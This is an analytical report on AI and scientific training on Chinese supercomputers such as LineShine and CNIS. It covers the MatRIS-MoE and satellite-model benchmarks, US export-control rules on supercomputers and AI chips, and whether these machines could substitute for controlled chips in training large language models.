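Zhou and colleagues wanted a model that predicts the forces between atoms. Like the network in Sugon's largest atomic simulation, it approximates slow quantum-mechanical calculations, but chemists can use it for many kinds of materials, drugs and catalysts.

The team's model, MatRIS-MoE, covers elements from across the periodic table. It was trained on 473 million arrangements of atoms, with energies and forces from quantum calculations. The network treats each arrangement as a graph in which lines connect nearby atoms. These lines, about 7,610 per arrangement and 3.6 trillion in total, play much the same role as tokens in a language model. MatRIS-MoE is a mixture of experts, and an atom's element determines which experts process it.

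The network predicts energy, and the force on an atom follows from how that energy changes when the atom moves slightly. This makes training harder. Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and gives an atom at position *x* the energy *wx*². The force is the negative slope of the energy, −2*wx*, so with *w* = 3 and *x* = 1 the model predicts a force of −6.

If the correct force is −4, training has to lower *w*. To find out by how much, the program has to calculate how fast the force changes with the weight, which is −2*x*. This is a second derivative of the energy, taken once with respect to position and once with respect to weight. Training a language model requires only the first derivatives of its loss.

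Each training step therefore has four phases:

1. The forward pass calculates the energy.
2. A first backward pass calculates the forces.
3. A double backward pass works back through both earlier phases to find how each weight affects the error in the forces.
4. A final backward pass does the same for the error in the energy.

This roughly doubles the computation and the memory for activations. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model also needs FP32 because simulations are stable only if the forces are accurate. This leaves the chips' fastest modes unused.

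### How Janus splits the work

Ordinary training software can't handle these second derivatives when it splits a model among processors, so the team wrote its own software, Janus. It divides the work in three ways within small groups of processes.

In Janus, each process stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser state, as in ZeRO. Janus reassembles the full weights for each of the four phases but combines the gradients only in the last.

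Second, Janus divides the graph of atoms, because the activations for a large graph would not fit in one process's memory.

Third, it divides the experts among the processes. The program can work out all the routing before the first layer starts, so it can count the atoms each expert will receive. It then assigns the experts in order, starting with the busiest, and gives each one to the process with the least work so far. Janus moves the experts instead of rerouting tokens as BaGuaLu's SWIPE did, so every atom reaches the right experts.

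To use the whole machine, Janus adds data parallelism among many such groups.

The team also tuned training for each machine. On CNIS, it converted expert traffic to FP16 before sending it between processes, which halved its volume. It scaled the values separately for each element because atoms of the same element tend to have similar values. With new code for the slowest operations and better overlap of communication with computation, training became 2.7 to 2.9 times as fast.

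The gain on LineShine was 4.1 to 5.0 times. PyTorch can overlap communication and computation on a GPU, but its CPU version lacks the necessary functions. The team imitated these functions by reserving five of the 38 cores in each cluster for communication and one for the operating system, which left 32 for computing. It also used the copying engines to bring matrices into HBM before each multiplication.

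### The same model on both machines

The team tested versions of MatRIS-MoE with 2.47 and 11.5 billion parameters, of which 0.56 and 2.89 billion were active:

| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 peak of the nodes used | 4.9 EFLOPS | 2.95 EFLOPS |
| 11.5-billion-parameter model | 1.20 EFLOPS (24.4%) | 1.05 EFLOPS (35.5%) |
| The same, including start-up | 1.03 EFLOPS (21.0%) | 0.76 EFLOPS (25.8%) |
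| 2.47-billion-parameter model | 0.86 EFLOPS (17.5%) | 0.75 EFLOPS (25.4%) |
| Efficiency on the full machine, larger batch | 90% | 94% |
| Efficiency on the full machine, same batch | 51% | 54% |

These are good results for a program that computes second derivatives and has many irregular operations. On CNIS, start-up took about 18 minutes and the 1,000 training steps took about 47 minutes. Start-up was a large share of the total time only because the test was short.

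The last two rows compare the full machine with an eighth of it. Training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes when the batch grew with the machine. (For CNIS, one of the paper's speed figures would give 86% instead of 94%.) With a fixed batch, eight times as many nodes made training only about four times as fast, because each process had smaller matrices to multiply and there were more copies to synchronise.

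Larger batches can also make the model worse. In a test on 1% of the data, increasing the batch size from 512 to 4,096 arrangements raised the final energy error by up to 10%. The largest batch on LineShine had about 15,000 arrangements.

According to the paper's summary, the training time for billion-parameter models falls "from weeks to hours". By the paper's operation counts, one pass through the data with the 11.5-billion-parameter model would take about 12 hours on CNIS. But those counts are based on covering 30 million arrangements in 1,000 steps. With a batch of 4,096, 1,000 steps would cover only about 4 million, and one full pass would take nearly four days.

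Zhou and colleagues didn't complete such a pass. They ran the 11.5-billion-parameter model only in the speed tests and fully trained only the smallest version, which has 1.09 billion parameters, 0.19 billion of them active. They don't report how long this training took or which machine they used.

The small model still matched or beat the best rival models in many of the team's accuracy tests. Its error in predicting the stiffness of materials under pressure was half that of UMA, a leading model that took 21 days to train on 256 Nvidia H200s. UMA did better on some other tests, such as those for small molecules.

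### The nearest thing to a language model

A brief search found no account of language-model training on either machine. Dongarra describes AI training and inference as uses of LineShine, and 14 teams submitted work done on it to the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, but none of the applications he describes is a language model.

The closest case is the model by Zhang and colleagues, a dense transformer with 6.3 billion parameters trained in BF16. It reconstructs satellite images from compressed versions, using what it learnt about the Earth's surface from past images. The compression ratio can reach 10,000 or more. The model's tokens represent pieces of images, but its computation is similar to a language model's.

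Zhang and colleagues first ran the model on a single node with standard PyTorch and the supplier's mathematics library, then improved the software step by step:

| Version | Time per training step |
|---|---|
| Standard software | 51.3 s |
| Selected data placed in HBM | 26.3 s |
| New code for the matrix and vector units | 7.7 s |
| Faster communication | 6.1 s |
| PyTorch's scheduling moved to a separate thread | 5.0 s |

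The last change reduced PyTorch's bookkeeping from about 24% of the running time to about 2%. In a GPU system, the host processor does this work while the GPU computes, but on LineShine it takes up time on the same cores that run the model.

On 20,480 nodes the model ran at 1.54 EFLOPS, a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues list an MFU of 2% for training on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that also uses Arm processors. ByteDance reached 55% when training a language model on 12,288 Nvidia A100s, and its total speed was also higher, at 2.17 EFLOPS.

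The speed tests lasted only 20 steps, but the team also continued training from an existing checkpoint. In 50 steps, the full machine reached a loss that a four-node run had not reached after more than 5,000. The full machine processes 5,120 times as much data per step, so its 50 steps covered about 50 times as much data as the small run's first 5,000. Zhang and colleagues see the result as a benefit of very large batches, but the comparison doesn't show that a model learns more from the same data when batches are larger.

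### What a language-model developer could expect

At 1.54 EFLOPS, training a 7-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens would take less than eight hours of computation. But with batches of 252 million tokens, the size used for the satellite model, the language model would get only about 4,000 weight updates.

With a more usual batch of 16 million tokens and the same load per node, the developer could train the model on about 1,300 nodes in around four days. This is practical, and LineShine could train more than a dozen such models at once. To train one model much faster, the developer would have to give each node less work, a change that halved the efficiency of MatRIS-MoE.

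The MatRIS-MoE results apply only partly to language models. Janus could probably provide useful methods for moving experts and overlapping communication, and the tests suggest that both machines can keep tens of thousands of chips working together for at least an hour or so. The utilisation figures are less helpful. Language models have larger, more regular matrices and need no second derivatives, which should raise utilisation. But they run in 16-bit formats, where arithmetic is faster, so memory and network delays take up a larger share of the running time.

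On LineShine, the satellite model ran only 1.3 times as fast in BF16 as MatRIS-MoE did in FP32, although the machine's BF16 peak is twice its FP32 peak. The two models are too different for a strict comparison, but the matrix units were not the only limit on speed.

CNIS has more potential for language models because its accelerators are seven times as fast in FP16 as in FP32. If a language model reached the 30% MFU that Huawei reported for its Ascend cluster, it would train at about 6.4 EFLOPS on CNIS, four times the satellite model's speed on LineShine. No published measurement of 16-bit training on CNIS supports that estimate yet. If Sugon did build CNIS, the best available hint that the hardware can train language models is Sugon's claim that customers have done so on about 10,000 cards of its cluster.

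### Could CPUs with matrix units replace GPUs?

In the summer of 2026, the supercomputing experts Jack Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka circulated a paper, *Do We Still Need GPUs?*, on using CPUs with matrix units for both AI and science. Its experimental part, led by Matsuoka, draws on the processors of Fugaku and LineShine. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a 24-page version of the paper from July.

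Dongarra's report on LineShine sets out the case for putting the matrix hardware inside the CPU. Scientific programs increasingly switch between simulation and neural networks. One program on LineShine simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice with one-kilometre spacing, and uses neural networks for some of the physics, which cuts the computation needed by 62%. The same LX2 cores can do both kinds of work on data in the same memory. On CNIS, data moving between the host processors and an accelerator must cross a link of 64 GB per second, a small fraction of the accelerator's memory speed.

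The MatRIS-MoE tests support this case for FP32 work. Each LX2 sustained about 29 TFLOPS, compared with 23 for a CNIS accelerator. LineShine's first place on HPCG shows that it also performs well on work that matrix units can't speed up.

Intel, Arm, IBM and the developers of the open RISC-V design have also added matrix instructions for CPUs, according to *CUTEv2* (2026). The companies behind x86 processors have since published another set, described in *Is x86 ready to ACE it?* (Lam and Nockert, 2026). *CUTEv2* notes that in many such designs, the size and bandwidth of the CPU's registers limit how much matrix work each instruction can do.

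Matsuoka used to be more sceptical about the value of matrix units for simulation. He told The Next Platform in an earlier interview that few programs that directly simulate physics use the kind of mathematics these units require. But he expected programmers to adapt their applications to new hardware. Wang and colleagues did so with their earthquake program. They found that dividing the ground into fewer pieces, each with a more complex mathematical description, suited the LX2's matrix units better and gave equally accurate results in less time.

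Advances in GPU computing could weaken the scientific case for such CPUs. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that GPUs can do much of the simulation work that seemed to be left to machines like LineShine as makers of AI chips cut back on FP64 hardware. The method splits each FP64 number into several 8-bit pieces and multiplies those. GPUs multiply 8-bit numbers so fast that they would otherwise spend much of the time waiting for memory, so the extra multiplications add almost no time. The overhead of splitting the numbers is still uncertain, and the argument covers only certain kinds of calculation.

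The evidence from LineShine is much less favourable to CPUs for language models. Zhang and colleagues had to make their software ten times faster on each node to reach 15.7% utilisation on the full machine, and other developers would have to reuse or repeat much of that work. The LX2 is also only about half as fast as the CNIS accelerator at 16-bit arithmetic.

Power consumption is another disadvantage. An LX2 uses 690 watts at its FP64 peak. An Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022, uses about the same power and has four times the 16-bit speed. The gap is much smaller in FP64, where LineShine does 52 billion operations per second per watt and the most efficient machine on the TOP500 list does 73 billion.

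## How US export rules treat the supercomputing centres and their suppliers

US export controls apply to the Shenzhen centre that owns LineShine and to the organisations that designed the Sunway, Tianhe and Sugon machines. Some rules restrict sales to named buyers, others restrict sales for use in any large supercomputer in China, and others restrict AI chips above certain speeds. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes all of these rules and publishes them in the Federal Register.

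### Who is on the Entity List, and why

BIS added the main supercomputing organisations to the Entity List in three steps:

| Date | Added | Licence policy | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology; centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Case-by-case review | Tianhe machines with US chips, believed to support nuclear explosive work |
| June 2019 | Sugon; three Hygon companies; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Presumption of denial | Military customers and owners; for Hygon, its ties to Sugon |
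| April 2021 | Phytium; two Sunway chip firms; centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Presumption of denial | Buying US goods for activities that support the military or weapons of mass destruction |

Exporters need a licence to send these organisations any item covered by the US Export Administration Regulations. These items include ordinary servers and commercial software from the United States, but not published open-source software such as PyTorch. Officials will normally refuse the licence under a presumption of denial.

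The Bureau of Industry and Security acted in 2015 because the university had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with US processors and circuit boards, according to the bureau's notice *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). The supercomputing centres at first got milder treatment than seven people and companies in the same notice, who were accused of supporting militants in Pakistan and Afghanistan and whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial.

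By 2019 the university's entry also carried a presumption of denial. BIS reported in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) that the university had bought goods under another name, using four addresses that weren't on the list. BIS named the university, Sugon and the Jiangnan institute as the three leaders of China's exascale programme. It said the institute, which is behind the Sunway line, belonged to a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers. The case against Hygon was less direct and rested on Sugon's majority ownership, which BIS believed created a significant risk.

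The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives one general reason for all seven additions and no details about any single centre. Its entry for the Shenzhen centre lists "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as an alias. A company with that name later helped develop LineShine.

Later additions to the list concentrated on chipmaking and AI. Huawei had been on it since 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC since 2020. In December 2024 BIS added another 140 organisations involved in making advanced chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had announced WuDao 2.0.

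A listing doesn't automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend the controls to affiliates of listed organisations, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

### Reaching chips made outside the United States

Under the early listings, US regulations often didn't cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory made for a Chinese supercomputer, even if the factory used American machines. BIS addressed this gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), explaining that many supercomputer parts depend on US technology but are made in other countries.

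The 2022 rule widened the controls on 28 organisations already on the list. They include the seven supercomputing centres in the table, the National University of Defense Technology, Sugon, Hygon, Phytium and the Sunway chip firms. A foreign-made product for any of them now needs a US licence if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Since nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, the rule covers most modern chips.

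The rule also restricts sales for any supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. It defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak performance of at least 100 PFLOPS in FP64, or 200 PFLOPS in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That volume is equivalent to a floor area of 6,400 square feet with a height of 6.5 feet.

Suppose a company in a third country wants to sell network chips for LineShine:

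1. **Speed.** One LX2 processor has an FP64 peak of 60.3 TFLOPS, so 1,659 of them reach 100 PFLOPS. They would fill 830 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes.
2. **Space.** Divided among 830 nodes, the permitted volume is 1.4 cubic metres per node, about the size of a whole server cabinet. LineShine would therefore meet the definition even with a single node in each cabinet.
3. **Use.** The rule covers the design, production, operation and repair of a supercomputer in China, so it applies to spare parts as well as new machines.
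4. **Origin of the part.** The network chips fall under the rule if the company or its factory relied on the specified US technology, software or equipment.
5. **Knowledge.** The seller must know that the chips are for the supercomputer. BIS can also notify a company directly that it needs a licence.

If all five conditions hold, the company needs a licence and should expect a refusal. Here it would need one anyway, because the Shenzhen centre is one of the 28 organisations. The supercomputer rule matters more for a machine whose owner isn't on the list.

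This calculation treats part of a large machine as a supercomputer if that part is fast enough. The space limit is harder for an older machine to meet. TaihuLight, for example, has a peak of 125.4 PFLOPS, so four fifths of the machine would have to fit into the permitted volume.

Speed in 16-bit formats doesn't count towards the legal definition of a supercomputer, so the Wuhan AI centre's 16-bit figure of 400 PFLOPS doesn't show whether the centre meets it. The CNIS accelerators also do FP64 arithmetic, and about 3,060 of the machine's 45,056 would be enough to reach the threshold.

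### Rules that test the chip

The rules on AI chips apply regardless of where the chips are installed. BIS introduced them in the same 2022 document as the supercomputer rules, initially with a presumption of denial for most sales to China. It expected 1,600 extra licence applications a year for the chips and related items, compared with five for the new section on supercomputers and chipmaking.

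A year later BIS changed how it measures chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The 2023 revision set the main limit at 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance relative to their area.

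At 241 TFLOPS in FP16, the LX2 has a TPP of about 3,860, which is below the main limit, although the area test might still cover it. An imported chip like the LX2 could still need a licence for use in a supercomputer. The CNIS accelerator, at 470 TFLOPS, has a TPP of 7,520, which is above the limit, so an imported chip like it would need a licence even if the buyer wanted a single card for a desktop computer.

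In January 2026 BIS relaxed the policy for some faster chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The seller must show that:

- the sale won't delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them;
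- shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half the number shipped to US customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use;
- an independent US laboratory has checked the chips' performance.

The seller must also certify that no rule on particular buyers or uses prohibits the sale. The relaxed policy therefore doesn't exempt the listed supercomputing centres from their Entity List restrictions.

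In November 2026 BIS issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 570 chips at the January limit. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

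As of December 2026, the main rules are:

| Transaction | US requirement |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to an eligible user in China | Licence, with case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
| Faster AI chips to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Restricted AI chips to a Chinese company's site abroad | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Restricted AI chips for a foreign data centre above the remote-access threshold | Licence |
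| Any item under US regulations to a listed supercomputing centre | Licence, usually with a presumption of denial |

In May 2026 guidance, BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to ship restricted chips to a Chinese company's foreign operations. The November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. The rule exempts US companies in those countries if the exporter files reports.

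US approval doesn't guarantee that chips reach China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. But Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also issues its own import licences, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries under them went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside mainland China.

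### Why a Chinese design still needs foreign suppliers

A processor designed in China can still depend on foreign factories, memory, design software and chipmaking tools. US rules cover all four.

Foreign contract chipmakers need a US licence to make most advanced chips for the listed designers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also requires factories to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips, even when the designer isn't listed. An approved designer can avoid this presumption, and a factory can sometimes overcome it with evidence about the chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

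BIS gave high-bandwidth memory (HBM) its own category in the AI chip rules in December 2024, as part of *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A Chinese chip designer who can't import HBM has to find a Chinese supplier or use slower memory.

Listed companies need a licence to buy chip-design software or receive updates to it from US suppliers. Even if a designer already has the software, a chip designed with it may count as a direct product of US software when a foreign factory makes it.

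Under the 2022 rule, Chinese chip factories can get certain advanced machines only under licence. The same applies to any US-controlled item that will help make advanced chips in China. Americans also need a licence to support such production, even if the equipment isn't American. The rule defined advanced logic chips as those from the 16- and 14-nanometre generations onward. Factories can keep using machines they already own, but they may have trouble getting parts and maintenance.

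As written, the 2022 rule covers some sales between two Chinese companies. If a Chinese factory uses the specified US equipment to make a processor for a listed centre, the factory may need a US licence to deliver it. The United States can't easily stop such a sale, but it can cut the factory off from future supplies.

### The SW26010-Pro's factory

The Next Platform's account that SMIC made the SW26010-Pro on a 14-nanometre process is plausible, because SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019, before the US tightened its controls on factory tools. The 2021 quantum-circuit simulation ran on 107,520 nodes with one processor each, so the factory had delivered at least that many working chips by then.

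A foreign factory could have made the processors without necessarily breaking the US rules of the time. The US added the Jiangnan institute to its Entity List in 2019 and the Sunway chip firms in 2021, but it didn't broadly restrict these organisations' access to foreign-made chips until October 2022. The evidence that SMIC made the processors comes mainly from The Next Platform's reporting, and there is no official statement from the designer or the factory.

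### The LX2 and its fast memory

The LX2's origin is harder to establish. Even if Huawei designed it, as the clues above suggest, another company must have manufactured it or supplied the factory's equipment.

LineShine's 45,360 processors contain 90,720 processor dies. The Shenzhen centre began developing the hardware in 2023, when the wider restrictions on foreign-made chips already applied to it. A foreign contract chipmaker would almost certainly have needed a US licence to make the dies, and BIS was likely to refuse one. The dies therefore most likely came from a Chinese factory, with SMIC the obvious candidate, but the restrictions don't rule out a foreign source. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by Taiwan's TSMC in a Huawei Ascend 910B, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

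The LX2's fast memory has unusual specifications for HBM, which supports Cozma's suspicion that it is a different, Chinese design. It has about 125 GB per second of bandwidth for each gigabyte, compared with 28 for the CNIS accelerator and 25 for Hygon's K100. This ratio fits many small, fast memory units better than a few large stacks of ordinary HBM.

LineShine contains about 1.45 million GB of this memory. Buying that much from a foreign supplier would have required a licence or a way to conceal the buyer, which is another reason to suspect a Chinese source. But the published bandwidth and capacity aren't enough to identify the manufacturer, and no supplier has publicly confirmed making the memory.

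## Whether these machines offer a way around AI chip controls

The Shenzhen centre was on the Entity List when it built LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list. Export rules have not kept China from building large scientific computers, but the controls on AI chips are meant to limit the models that Chinese developers can train and run. National supercomputers would be a way around those controls only if developers could train competitive models on them in a reasonable time.

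### Six machines compared

In the table, Tianhe-3's peak assumes 110,000 processors at about 65 TFLOPS each. The Sugon 8000 has a range because of uncertainty about its accelerators. A dash marks a figure missing from the papers and announcements on that machine's AI work.

| | New Generation Sunway | Tianhe-3 | LineShine | CNIS | Sugon 8000 | Cloud Brain II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 5.3 EFLOPS | 7.1 EFLOPS | 10.9 EFLOPS | 21.2 EFLOPS | 19–49 EFLOPS | 1.05 EFLOPS |
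| Nvidia H100 equivalents | 5,400 | 7,200 | 11,000 | 21,400 | 19,000–50,000 | 1,100 |
| Best training speed | 1.18 EFLOPS, mixed precision | 4.7 PFLOPS, on 256 processors | 1.54 EFLOPS, BF16 | 1.05 EFLOPS, FP32 | — | — |
| Memory per processor | 96 GB | About 80 GB usable | 32 GB fast, 256 GB DDR5 | 64 GB | — | 32 GB |
| Network | 25 GB/s per node | 3.7 GB/s between clusters | 200 GB/s per node | 200 GB/s per node | 50 GB/s per link | — |
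| Power | — | — | 42.2 MW | — | — | — |
| Largest language model fully trained | None known | None known | None known | None known | One, unnamed, by Sugon's account | PanGu-α, 207 billion parameters, "under-trained" |

Of the six machines, Cloud Brain II has the lowest peak performance and the best-documented large language model. It is also the only one designed mainly for AI.

### Measured in H100s

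The Nvidia H100, which has a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOPS, has become the usual unit for comparing clusters. Its peak speed equals that of about 18 Sunway processors, four LX2s or two CNIS accelerators. This comparison leaves out differences in memory, networks and software.

Epoch AI publishes similar counts for large data centres. It compares chips by their 8-bit speeds, using 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That is twice the H100's 16-bit speed, so the two methods give the same count for any chip that is also twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If the Sunway processor has no faster 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's method would put the New Generation Sunway at only about 2,700 H100s.

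Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's list of the largest sites in late 2026. The Zhangbei figure comes from Epoch AI's data on how sites have grown, and the Horinger figure is the estimate given earlier for Huawei's campus.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Compared with CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 69 times |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 48 times |
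| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 38 times |
| Zhangbei, Hebei (Alibaba) | About 130,000 | 6 times |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | About 81,000 | 4 times |

Colossus 2 has about 270 times the peak performance of the New Generation Sunway. The four scientific supercomputers together have the computing power of about 45,000 H100s. Adding the highest estimate for the Sugon 8000 brings the total to 95,000, which is less than Alibaba's single site. CNIS may already be part of the Sugon 8000.

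The gap is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest at that time had about 80,000 H100 equivalents, almost four times as many as CNIS has now.

China's official "intelligent computing" total of 2,185 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, or one and a half times Colossus 2. The four scientific machines would add 2% to that total, so they would do little to relieve any shortage of AI computing power that the controls cause.

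### How long a training run would take

BaGuaLu's best speed, 1.18 EFLOPS, gives a rough idea of which models a Sunway machine could train. Three of the runs in the table below have published or estimated operation counts:

- GPT-3 needed about 3.1×10^23 FLOP.
- DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, needed about 3.3×10^24.
- Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, needed about 5×10^26 and is the largest known run in Epoch AI's overview.

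The same overview estimates that training compute for leading language models grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a leading run in mid-2026 would need about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, though this is a projection rather than an estimate for a particular model.

| Training run | New Generation Sunway, 1.18 EFLOPS | LineShine, 1.54 EFLOPS | CNIS, 6.4 EFLOPS (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 days | 2 days | 13 hours |
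| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 days | 25 days | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | 13 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| Projected 2026 run | 67 years | 51 years | 12 years |

Colossus 2 could finish the projected run in about eight weeks at 35% utilisation. Even if the projection is too high by a factor of two, the Sunway machine would need more than 30 years.

The estimates for the Chinese machines generously assume that the whole machine runs one job without interruption, that every operation is useful, and that the model runs as fast as the one used in the speed test. If BaGuaLu recomputed its layers to save memory, a quarter of its operations were repeats, and training DeepSeek-V3 would take 43 days instead of 32. DeepSeek-V3's eight experts per token would also create far more traffic than the single expert assumed for BaGuaLu. The speed for CNIS is the earlier estimate based on Huawei's utilisation, not a measurement.

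A developer also needs much more computing time than the final training run takes, because most of it goes into experiments and smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up about 12% of research computing in 2025 at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its video models. If DeepSeek had the same ratio, developing V3 would have occupied 96,000 Sunway nodes for almost nine months instead of one.

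An exascale supercomputer could in theory train a good 2024 model within weeks, but it could not train a leading 2026 model.

### Where the speed is lost

The Sunway processor's memory and arithmetic are both slow in absolute terms, but utilisation depends on the ratio between their speeds. The table gives this ratio, followed by the equivalent ratio for data from other nodes. The H100 figures assume a memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second and one 400-gigabit link per GPU, which is a common arrangement.

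| Processor | 16-bit operations per byte from memory | 16-bit operations per byte from the network |
|---|---|---|
| LX2 | 60 | 2,400 |
| SW26010-Pro | 180 | 2,200 |
| CNIS accelerator | 261 | 18,800 |
| Nvidia H100 | 295 | 19,800 |
| MT-3000 | 540 | — |

Lower numbers are better, and the Sunway processor beats the H100 in both columns. Even between supernodes, where bandwidth is lowest, the Sunway ratio is only about 11,800. H100s in the same server have a much faster connection, with a ratio of about 2,200. The MT-3000 is the only processor in the table with clearly worse memory than the H100 relative to its speed.

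Memory and network bandwidth therefore can't explain why BaGuaLu reached 22% of peak while good GPU software reaches 35% or more. Some of the loss occurs inside the chip, because the BaGuaLu team had to run sensitive layers in FP32. Based on the earlier estimate of what mixed precision sped up, the parts it didn't speed up took about two thirds of the remaining running time.

The rest comes from the number of processors. Sunway needs 96,000 nodes to match 5,400 H100s, so each node gets a much smaller share of every batch than each H100 would. Each node therefore works with smaller matrices and sends smaller messages, and good bandwidth does little to help with either.

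Better software could recover part of the loss, but the main problem is the amount of hardware. Raising utilisation from 22% to 44% would only halve the training times, and the projected 2026 run would still take over 30 years.

### The case for using supercomputers

The researchers who work on these machines are the most optimistic about them. Zhou and colleagues call exascale supercomputers "unequivocally the ideal platforms" for the next generation of workloads, because the machines combine high-precision arithmetic with fast memory and tightly connected processors. But the workloads they mean are scientific ones that mix simulation with AI, and they make no such claim about language models.

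Another argument for this route is that the chips are designed in China. A foreign company can't withdraw the design of the SW26010-Pro or the LX2, and the controls limit the tools available to Chinese factories but haven't stopped them from making processors. A national machine also doesn't have to make a profit.

Money probably isn't the main limit. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle site at $35 billion when it had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, a machine equivalent to CNIS would cost about $1.1 billion. A government could afford many such machines if it could get enough chips. Private companies in the United States can afford even more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

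Ample electricity could also make up for inefficient chips. LineShine has about 260 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. Matching Colossus 2 would take 133 LineShines drawing 5.6 gigawatts, more than a third of the combined power capacity of all 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database. China might be able to supply that much power, but the machines would also need six million LX2 processors.

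The best evidence that supercomputers could offer a way around the chip controls comes from outside China, where scientific supercomputers have already trained complete language models. The Swiss supercomputer Alps trained the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus on Nvidia chips. Aurora, an American exascale supercomputer in Illinois, is closer to the Chinese case because it uses Intel GPUs and can't rely on Nvidia's software. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Intel trained models on Aurora.

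The team used 3,072 GPU tiles (an Intel GPU has two), or 2.4% of the machine, to train a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, on 4 trillion tokens. The model averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests. OLMoE, a public model of the same design, was trained on 1.3 passes through the same data instead of one and scored 68.5%. No published work on a Chinese scientific supercomputer reports a complete language model training run like this one, with a result that others can compare.

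However, the run was small, using about 3×10^22 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-3's total. The largest model, with 220 billion parameters, processed only 100 billion tokens. Vooturi and colleagues spread this model over up to 12,288 tiles and kept about 90% of the efficiency they had on 384 tiles, but the batch size grew with the number of tiles.

Even with PyTorch and help from Intel's engineers, the team had to write a training library and custom code for the model's experts. This work and an improved optimiser made training up to 1.71 times as fast. In one case, the team gained speed by having each processor send all its tokens to every other processor in its group. This sent more data than necessary, but Intel's communication library handled the regular pattern better than an All-to-All.

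At BaGuaLu's speed, the New Generation Sunway could do the arithmetic for the smaller Aurora model in about seven hours. But with the team's batches of 6.3 million tokens, each of the 96,000 Sunway nodes would receive only 66 tokens per step. Aurora is a better guide to CNIS and the Sugon 8000 than to Sunway or LineShine, because CNIS and the Sugon 8000 also have GPU-type accelerators.

### Competition for wafers and memory

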